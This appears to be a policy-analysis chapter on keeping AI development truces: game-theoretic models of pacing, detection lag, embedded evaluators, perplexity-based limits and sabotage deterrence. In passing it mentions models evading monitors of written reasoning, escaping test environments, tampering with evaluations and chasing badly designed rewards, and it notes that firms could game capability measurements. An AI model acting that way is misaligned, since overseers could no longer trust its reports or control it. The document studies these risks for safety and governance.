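One of the paper's examples shows how much rivalry matters. Two things change as development proceeds in this example. Each unit of a firm's own development raises the shared market's value to that firm by 0.3, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, after about 1.0 units. If instead the more advanced firm gets a larger share, and the strength of this effect (γ in the paper) is 1, pulling ahead when the firms are level is worth an extra 0.5. The latest stopping point is then where the hazard reaches 0.8, after about 3.5 units.

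| | Units of development | Hazard at the end | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market always split evenly | 1.0 | 0.3 | 22% |
| Larger share for the more advanced firm | 3.5 | 0.8 | 78% |

When rivalry is this strong, both firms keep going until the latest possible point in every equilibrium. Restraint in this model is self-enforcing and certain to occur, but a disaster has probably happened before it begins.

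The result also depends on the danger ending when development does. In the July version, Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where systems remain as dangerous as they were when the firms stopped. The firms then face the existing danger whether or not they stop, so they care only about how much more danger further development would add. Raising the danger by the same amount at every stage of development makes them race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect. In the example, with a discount rate of 0.1, there would no longer be a latest stopping point.

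If firms could restart, the latest stopping point would also disappear, because a threat to resume could keep a race going past it. But the same kind of threat could hold the firms to a much earlier stop, as the grim trigger does under pacing. Both models assume that firms see each other's moves immediately. In several cases, restraint is harder when firms see those moves late or doubt a rival's rationality.

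### What faster development does to a truce

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a firm's top speed is fixed, but AI that does AI research would raise it. The calculations below extend Fudenberg and Koh's model to that case and are not in their paper.

Suppose both firms can now develop at speed k instead of 1, while safety still rises at speed g and the hazard above the threshold is constant. The lower cutoff becomes (k − g)(α − β), the amount that racing together adds to the growth rate of profits. In the example, this is k − 0.5, which exceeds the hazard of 0.9 once k is above 1.4, so pacing fails. If AI speeds up safety research by the same factor, the cutoff is 0.5k, and pacing fails once k is above 1.8. Pacing would fail in either case if speed doubled, which is about what METR estimated for Anthropic.

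Speeding up safety and development equally still changes the truce. The danger is a chance of disaster per year, and each year of racing now brings twice as much progress, so the firms face the same danger for a larger reward.

A hazard that grows with distance above the threshold has the opposite effect, because faster firms reach serious danger sooner. The table shows what starting level on the threshold is worth to each firm.

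| | Both race | Both pace |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| *Constant hazard* | | |
| Top speed doubles | 0.526 | 0.400 |
| Top speed and safety both double | 0.526 | 0.500 |
| *Hazard that grows with distance* | | |
| Top speed doubles | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| Top speed and safety both double | 0.371 | 0.500 |

Faster development breaks the truce if most of the danger comes from crossing the threshold at all, but strengthens it if the danger keeps growing past that point. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for AI. Firms' beliefs matter too, because a company that thinks it has already taken the main risk has little reason to fear going further.

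A higher top speed can also weaken a truce without breaking it. With the constant hazard, pacing is still an equilibrium for firms on the threshold after a 30% rise in top speed. But the longest pause they would accept if they were above the threshold falls from 15 months to about three and a half.

The truce is more fragile when the firms' gains are unequal. If only one firm gets faster, it breaks the truce once its top speed passes 1.2, compared with 1.4 when both speed up. Its rival can still race in response but can't keep up, so the punishment is weaker. Evidence from 2026 suggested that AI might be speeding up some companies' research more than others', and in this example a 20% difference would be enough to break the truce.

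With recursive self-improvement, a firm's top speed would depend on its capability, so racing would also bring forward the time when it can go faster. Suppose reaching a certain capability doubles both firms' top speed, with safety unchanged and the hazard constant. The firms know they will race after that point. They can still keep a truce at first, because either would respond immediately to a breach, but it is in their interest to end it when they are about 13 months of full-speed work from the doubling. Years of successful pacing would then be weak evidence of whether the truce would survive the approach of full recursive self-improvement.

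### Beyond two firms and a known threshold

Several companies and at least two states could compete at the frontier, and a truce has to suit all of them. A company close to bankruptcy, or a government that expects to lose power soon, may care too little about the future for a grim trigger to deter it. In Gan's takeoff model, moving from two labs to three raises the share of compute that each devotes to research from 11% to 50%, and the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. With four labs, each devotes as much compute to research as it can, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. These figures suggest that each lab would be more tempted to break a truce among four, but they don't show that the truce would fail, because labs in the model can't respond to a breach.

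As in the one-shot models, the outcome also depends on how the dangers from different firms combine. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a second firm at the frontier adds none. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) uses a one-shot game to show that this assumption can change the players' incentives. If each player that starts recursive self-improvement gains 1 but does 0.75 of damage to everyone, two players are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the total damage to each player is 1.5 whether one or both start, they are in a stag hunt. Added danger is more useful as a deterrent when the game is repeated, because a rival that retaliates by racing then increases the danger to the firm that first broke the common pace.

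Gan's model also includes compounding progress. Research becomes ten times as productive over the takeoff, so the second half of the capability gain takes only about three of the 18 months and carries three quarters of the total hazard. A truce that covered the first 15 months' work and then collapsed would give safety research more time, but the labs would still race through the most dangerous part. A modest common slowdown, with one rule holding all three labs to the best pace that delayed them by no more than a year, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

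Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, like Tan's, leave out the possibility that companies could speed up safety progress by spending more on it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress always favours pacing. Gan finds a less encouraging effect among labs that are already racing. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe at an unchanged pace would fall from 75% to 63%, but the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, which would undo some of the gain. Safety spending may therefore do more good during a truce than during a race.

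A pause is a simple way to let safety catch up, provided that safety research continues. In one version of the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 27% if two countries both stop capability research for 12 months, and to 29% if only one does. The main advantage of a joint pause over a pause by one country is that neither falls behind, which might persuade them to agree to it.

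The hardest assumption to satisfy may be that everyone knows where the safety threshold is. A company that thinks the frontier is still below the threshold sees no danger in racing up to it. A rival that puts the threshold lower would see this as a breach, which under a grim trigger would start a permanent race. A pessimistic company can also break a truce. With the constant hazard in the example, a company that thinks the frontier is a year's worth of development above the threshold would need a two-year pause to be safe. It would not accept a pause that long, so it races, even though a less worried rival would have waited.

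A milder punishment would limit the damage from such disagreements. In the yearly game at the start of this section, each company gets 2 less a year under racing than under restraint. A false alarm therefore loses each company 2 in total if the punishment lasts one year, and 2 in every later year under a grim trigger. However, a one-year punishment deters only companies that care at least half as much about next year as about this one.

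## Whether a breach can be seen in time

The threat of a race deters a company from cheating only if its rival will find out. In the yearly prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a company that broke the truce gained 1 in the first year and lost 2 in every later year, because its rival had noticed by then. If the rival takes longer to notice, the cheater gains 1 every year until it does. Under a grim trigger, the truce holds only if the company values a payoff at the time of discovery at least a third as much as the same payoff today. A company that values each year's payoff at 80% of the previous year's will keep the truce if its rival would notice a breach within four years (0.8^4 ≈ 0.410), but will cheat if noticing would take five (0.8^5 ≈ 0.328).

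This delay, called the detection lag, matters more in AI development than in the yearly game, because a company that races in secret also ends up ahead.

### How long a delay a truce can survive

In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm keeps new models internal for a fixed delay before deploying them. During the delay, the models are invisible to the rival, earn no profit and create no danger. A firm that races while its rival keeps to the pace of safety builds up a hidden lead equal to the delay multiplied by the difference between their speeds. Once the rival notices, it can race too, but it never closes the gap because both firms have the same top speed.

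For the main example with a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula makes cheating worth

0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L)

where L is the lag. With no lag this is 0.345, the value of an open race. With an endless lag it is 0.417, the value of racing forever against a rival that never notices. Keeping the truce is worth 0.400, which equals the value of cheating when L is 0.61. If the model's unit of time is ten years, as before, the truce survives a lag of up to about six years. A firm that cheated for that long would gain a lead worth three years of full-speed development.

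The detection lag matters only when the effective hazard is intermediate. Below the lower cutoff from the previous section (0.5 in the example), no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. Above the upper cutoff (1.0), each firm would keep to the safe pace even if its rival raced, so neither needs to watch the other. Between the cutoffs, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so quick detection makes a truce possible but does not guarantee it.

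Six years is much longer than AI companies usually keep a model private. But the limit shrinks quickly if AI raises the firms' top speed. The paper does not cover that case. The table extends the formula to it and leaves the speed of safety research unchanged.

| Firms' top speed | Longest lag the truce survives |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.1 years |
| 1.1 | 2.6 years |
| 1.2 | 16 months |
| 1.3 | 6 months |
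| 1.4 | None |

The limits in years depend on an arbitrary choice of time unit, but the proportions between them don't. Developing AI 30% faster cuts the longest tolerable lag by more than 90%. If safety research also speeds up by 30%, the limit is about two years instead of six months.

The assumption that hidden models do nothing until a firm deploys them is doubtful. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal. Companies also use unreleased models for research, so a cheater could benefit from its secret progress immediately. This benefit makes cheating more tempting than the assumption implies, while the danger from internal models makes it less tempting.

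### When a rival might never stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, so the difficulty is getting a firm to stop first. News that a firm has stopped reaches its rival after a random delay. Until then, the rival takes some of the firm's profits and keeps advancing the technology to more dangerous levels. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the news is likely enough to arrive before a disaster.

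In a version where the hazard is constant, racing forever is an equilibrium if the rate at which news arrives is below

rα ÷ (λ − α + β)

where r is the discount rate, λ is the hazard, α is how fast a firm's own development raises its profit, and β is how fast its rival's development lowers it. In their example, r is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and λ is 1. The formula gives 1/15, so the news can take 15 units of time on average before endless racing becomes an equilibrium. At that hazard, a disaster takes only one unit on average, and the news has about a 6% chance of arriving first. That is enough because two firms that have both stopped get 10 each, compared with about 1.2 if they race forever. With a hazard of 0.6, the news would have to arrive within 7 units on average, which gives it about a 19% chance of beating the disaster.

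When the news is slower than this, both firms still stop in some equilibria. When it is faster, the race eventually ends in every equilibrium, but each firm would prefer to stop second. If the news is fast enough, the firms go past the safe stopping point only by an amount that shrinks as the average delay gets shorter.

Doubts about the rival are a bigger problem. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be irrational and race forever. If a firm thinks its rival is very likely to be irrational, the risk that the rival won't stop in response is too high, and every equilibrium is an endless race. In the example, with an average delay of 4 units, this happens if the chance that the rival is rational is below about 7%, or below about 34% if the hazard is 0.6.

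When a firm trusts its rival a little more, faster news can make things worse before it makes them better. The table shows what four plans are worth to a firm that thinks its rival has an 8.3% chance of being rational. The first two columns assume that a rational rival will stop on an agreed date, and the third assumes it will stop only when it hears that the firm has stopped.

| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
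|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.81 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

When the delay is 4 units, waiting for proof that the other firm has stopped is too dangerous, so the firms can agree to stop together. When it is 1 unit, each firm would rather wait for proof than stop on the agreed date. But if both wait, the proof never comes, and stopping first is still worth less to a firm than racing forever, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is much shorter. In this example, endless racing is the only outcome at delays between about 0.56 and 2.3 units.

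Faster news doesn't fully fix the problem either. The chance that two rational firms race forever can still be up to 56% at a delay of 0.25, and up to 30% even with instant news.

The trap arises when stopping is permanent and monitoring is good enough to make waiting attractive but too slow to make stopping first safe. Under a pacing agreement, a company can speed up again, so it risks less by slowing down first, and the case for faster detection is more straightforward.

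### What leaves a trace

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to find, since satellites can photograph them and they use as much electricity as a town. The chips are harder to track because a state could spread them across many ordinary buildings. Inspectors would have to count them from the factory onwards, and any count has a margin of error.

That margin could hide a large training run. Suppose a state has 5 million advanced chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, and inspectors can account for 99% of them. (The number of chips and their speed are invented.) The missing 50,000 chips could do 10^26 operations in about two months. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing than that to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic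 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

But a research programme takes more than a single training run. If progress depends on large numbers of experiments, as Tadepalli argues, a secret project with 50,000 chips would have trouble keeping up with an open one with millions. Under a pacing agreement, though, the secret project only has to beat the agreed pace to gain an advantage.

Inspectors can find a company's chips without knowing what they are doing, because the company uses the same hardware to answer customers, run experiments and train models. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, so from outside it can look a lot like serving customers. Inspectors would probably need the company's own records to tell the two apart.

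Better algorithms weaken limits on compute even if nobody cheats. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, then after three years a fixed cap allows a model that would originally have needed eight times the cap. If it halves every six months, the cap allows a model that would originally have needed 64 times the cap.

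Better algorithms also make evasion easier. A run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 of the chips in the example above about nine and a half months. If algorithms became eight times as efficient, 1,250 chips could produce the same capability in the same time. Inspectors who could reliably find any site with more than 5,000 chips would find the first project but miss the second.

A cap on computing therefore has to fall as algorithms improve, unless safety improves just as fast. Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient every year, while each year's safety research makes it acceptable to train models that would have needed 50% more computing with the previous year's algorithms. The cap then has to fall by 25% a year. To set it correctly, the inspectors would need to know how efficient each company's best algorithms are, which is one of the things companies most want to keep secret.

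Models that a company hasn't released leave even less evidence. thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made that argument untenable. Outsiders relying on public releases would have missed part of the change when they most needed to know about it.

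Algorithmic research is the hardest activity to detect. A new idea may take a few lines of code and some experiments on a small number of chips, and a researcher can carry it to another company in their head. Inspectors would need access to code, experiment records and staff to check compliance with a limit on such research.

Governments have not yet built much of what they would need to detect a breach in time. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures for the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification.

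### Inspectors inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. He called this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable, and compared it to the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for others, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same.

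Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example of an evaluator that could shorten the detection lag. An evaluator can do this only if it can see how capable the internal models are and rivals learn about those capabilities soon enough to respond. The arrangements that began in October and November only partly meet those conditions.

| Company and evaluator | Task | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
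| Anthropic: SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
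| OpenAI: Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the original promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. The METR employees may not see model architecture, which matters for pacing because a better architecture can get more capability from the same chips.

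OpenAI's programme is further from what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI also gets to approve each member of the assessment team in many cases.

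According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. That is far more than outsiders get when they test a finished product. OpenAI also lets the assessors ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. It says that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

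But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for a pacing agreement, because an evaluator who studies one training run cannot tell whether another is under way.

Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so outsiders could at least learn that a question remained open.

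The results also have to come out quickly. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, and in the table above, a truce between firms with a top speed of 1.3 could survive a lag of at most six months. Transluce's restriction is a more basic problem, because a rival would need the results on internal-only models. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic did reveal a company's internal pace, but it was a separate project. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish distinguished this study from the work of the embedded evaluators the company was inviting as part of its commitment to pacing.

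Payment and other business ties could also influence evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models, as well as tokens, the units in which they sell AI use. Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's AI business, will lead another evaluation. Anthropic is paying Accenture, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

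Even an independent evaluator with full access may have too much to read. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. This problem will grow as companies run more agents, unless the tools for checking them improve.

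*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law could cover companies that didn't volunteer and give evaluators the narrower question of whether a company had stayed within its limit. An evaluator could quickly report the answer to rivals without explaining how the company's algorithms worked. But everyone would first have to agree on how to measure the limit.

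### What to measure

In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits they would move only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested basing the limits on perplexity and other measurements. Free Press Journal reports that companies would stay within the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning. They would then set the next limit and milestone.

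Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). At a log-perplexity of 0.91, about the level of GPT-4, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 40% (geometric average). At 0.76, the probability is about 47%. An OpenAI model at that level began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics after an upgrade.

A limit on perplexity has an important advantage over counting chips, because it doesn't loosen when a company finds a more efficient way to train. The METR employee quoted by thezvi therefore considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one. OpenAI also argues that progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is likely to remain informative after today's tests become too easy.

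But perplexity leaves out much of what happens after pretraining. Replying on 4 December, Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with the models' scores on the capability index that Anthropic uses internally.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss (log-perplexity), but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Reinforcement learning can account for such gains because it can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

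Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure. They could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. The limit could then make models less safe while they kept becoming more capable. Unlike a company trying to impress customers, one close to the limit has a reason to want a bad score. It could give inspectors an older version of the model or choose text that the model predicts poorly. Inspectors would therefore have to choose both the model and the text, which requires access inside the company.

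Scores are also hard to compare between companies because, as thezvi notes, they depend on how each company splits text into tokens and on its data and training methods. Measuring prediction per character instead of per token would remove the effect of different tokens. Testing every model on the same secret texts would help with differences in data, though each model would still do better on the kinds of writing it was trained on.

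Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using perplexity as the only limit on capability, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Pachocki also wants to limit pretraining until companies can monitor its results. Kaplan accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning internally, where monitors that read their written reasoning can't see it. Perplexity could therefore be a useful warning that monitoring is getting harder, even when it is a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan still thinks more capable monitoring models could help track particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation.

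Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and embedded auditors, rather than rely on a single limit on pretraining. Companies would also have to wait before using a new frontier model internally to develop its successor. An embedded evaluator could check much of this rule by comparing the date the model finished training with the date researchers or agents first used it. A company might try to get around the rule by using an unfinished version, so the waiting period would have to cover those too.

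## Sudden shifts in power and deterrence by sabotage

In the models so far, a state or company that catches its rival breaking a truce responds by racing too. A state can also attack while it still has the strength. It might attack even a rival that has kept every promise, because of what that rival will be able to do later.

James Fearon explained why shifts in power can lead to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War is costly, so two states that agree on how a war would probably go should both prefer a settlement. But if one of them is getting stronger, they face a commitment problem. The stronger state will later be able, and tempted, to demand better terms, and nobody can hold it to a promise not to, so the bargain can fail.

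Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, and each values next year's prize at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The declining state has even odds of winning the whole stream in a war today and would lose 1 in the fighting whatever the outcome, so war is worth 4 to it. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer at most all of this year's prize. That is enough only if the declining state expects to keep at least a third of the prize in later years. If it expects to keep 5%, peace is worth 1.45 and it fights, while at 45% peace is worth 5.05 and it waits.

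A state with a 15% chance of winning a war can insist on 5% of the prize. If its chance drops from 50% to 15% within a year, no offer can prevent war. But if the same drop is spread over seven years, at five points a year, its rising rival can prevent war by offering it 85% of the prize in the first year, falling to 55% in the seventh. The rival gains from this because it avoids a war too.

Fast recursive self-improvement could complete the shift in power before governments can make a bargain and carry it out. Pacing would therefore reduce the danger of war as well as give safety research more time. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable. That might be true if the rivals advanced together, but in the example, a fast change in their relative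 strength causes the war.

The losses from fighting itself matter too. If war would cause the declining state losses greater than 3.55, it would accept even the bad peace, and a nuclear war would cause far greater losses than that. Disabling a few data centres looks likely to cause it much smaller losses.

### A threat meant to keep the peace

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using states' temptation to attack each other's AI projects to encourage restraint. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on its data centres. No state would make the attempt if they all expected this response.

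Deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can see the project, can stop it, know when to act, and don't expect ruinous retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt all four. They say a state might hide a project by building data centres underground or spreading training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, and that AI companies' poor security leaves their work open to foreign spies. This is a good answer about finding data centres but a less convincing one about what happens inside them, since even a rival that can watch a project may misjudge how dangerous its AI is. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds it hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war.

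Rivals also need time to act. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis writes that a key assumption is that states can detect and interrupt AI progress early enough to prevent the dangerous system. He also argues that full recursive self-improvement might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could set an earlier trigger if they had better information about one another's projects.

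Whether sabotage would stop a project is also uncertain. Mazarr argues that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states could also target the supply chains for the best AI chips, which are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

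But the threat of an attack that usually works may still not deter a state. Abecassis and a group at RAND both observe that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to a state, the project costs 1, and rivals stop 80% of attempts. Trying then has an expected value of 1 (20% of 10, minus the cost of 1), compared with 0 for holding back. To deter the state, rivals would have to stop more than 90% of attempts or make its losses from failure much larger than the project's cost.

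Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would go ahead with its project in the face of a robust response, but they argue that the threat would be useful even if it did. The state would have to spend money on protecting the project instead of on research, and the protection would reveal its intentions. In that case, though, MAIM would only slow the race and give warning of it.

### When to strike, and what happens next

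A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a definite trigger, a large fleet of fully autonomous AIs developing the next generation of AI. They also think some ambiguity can help. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that threshold lies.

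Evidence from 2026 suggests their trigger would be hard to apply. OpenAI's agents completed a growing share of its research tasks during the year, while people still did most of the high-level planning. If that trend continues, there may be no clear date on which assistance becomes autonomy, and a company could keep a few people nominally in charge for as long as it liked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that MAIM can deter only if key decision-makers already believe in it, and that in a crisis there may always be one who hasn't heard of it.

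Retaliation may be the hardest problem for deterrence by sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, and if American leaders expected that, the threat of sabotage would do little to deter them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is a form of preemption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and that it can deter even when nobody knows who carried out an attack. They want states to agree on an escalation ladder that starts with minor disruption. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the comparison is weak evidence about a conflict between the United States and China. Anonymity might protect the attacker, but it makes an attack a poor way to warn a rival, and the victim might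 blame the wrong country.

Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest reply is that many of these dangers come from the race itself. States that fear a rival's superintelligence will consider sabotage with or without a doctrine for it, and talks about triggers and verification could make their behaviour more predictable. That is a good reason to hold the talks, but it doesn't settle whether the threats would then produce restraint.

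### Sabotage without restraint

Root's simplest game, in which the United States and China sabotage each other, is a prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest by cooperating, but the prospect of sabotage restrains neither.

Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might bring, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the competition more unstable. Repeated play made truces possible in the models discussed earlier because a state could punish a breach later, but a state can't count on doing that if a new weapon or a first strike could disable it. In these games, the ability to hurt a rival makes the situation worse, and only the shared dangers that Root adds last, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, might improve it.

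Mazarr expects MAIM to create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and thinks it is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on each side being able to strike back after an attack, so that neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on states being ready to strike first.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect its data centres and the rest of society against attacks and accidents. His plan relies on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If it does, the situation resembles the seven-year decline in the example, and peace can hold. If one state could pull ahead within a year, its rival would have the same reason as before to break a promise not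 to attack. Mazarr accepts that leaders might behave differently if they came to believe that a single decisive threshold lay ahead.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, with a strategy that explicitly doesn't try to win the race or limit its pace. Resilience could therefore prevent a war while AI development continued as fast as before. Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, because a rival's threat to attack a state's data centres works only if they are exposed enough.

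### Plan A and its kill switches

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combines a negotiated slowdown with a threat of destruction. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They ban runaway AI-driven research, require companies to publish what happens in their research data centres, and let other countries and companies catch up. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development at roughly the level of the best human experts, and they can extend the pause until alignment is solved.

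Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the deal has to benefit each side even if that side expects the other to cheat as much as possible. Much of this depends on verification, but the plan also prepares for the deal collapsing. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the world would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away if the deal broke down in 2033.

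Plan A therefore gives each country the means to destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without firing missiles at anyone's homeland. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres could expect to lose its own. Kokotajlo wants the losses to be heavy so that nobody uses the threat in a dispute over tariffs.

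Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that stockpiling so much computing power could make the eventual disaster worse. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion (runaway recursive self-improvement) about five times as fast.

| When the deal breaks down | Computing power compared with 2030 | An explosion that would have taken a year now takes |
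|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day |

This worsens the commitment problem. The longer the deal lasts, the more suddenly either country could overtake the other by breaking it, and the more reason each has to move first. If detecting the cheating or destroying the data centres took even a few days, it could be too late. Davidson also worries that a cheater could secretly disable the kill switches or copy its models elsewhere before losing its data centres.

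Davidson's greatest concern is that nobody would choose to carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from launching its missiles. Under Plan A, the same fear could stop a country from punishing a breach. Suppose the United States breaks the deal, and China would lose 30 if both countries' data centres were destroyed, or 100 if the American project led to disaster or domination. China should strike only if it thinks that outcome is more than 30% likely. If its economy came to depend on AI so heavily that the loss rose to 60, the chance would have to be above 60%. The same is true if the loss stays at 30 but the strike would remove only half the danger because the United States had already copied its models. (These numbers are invented.)

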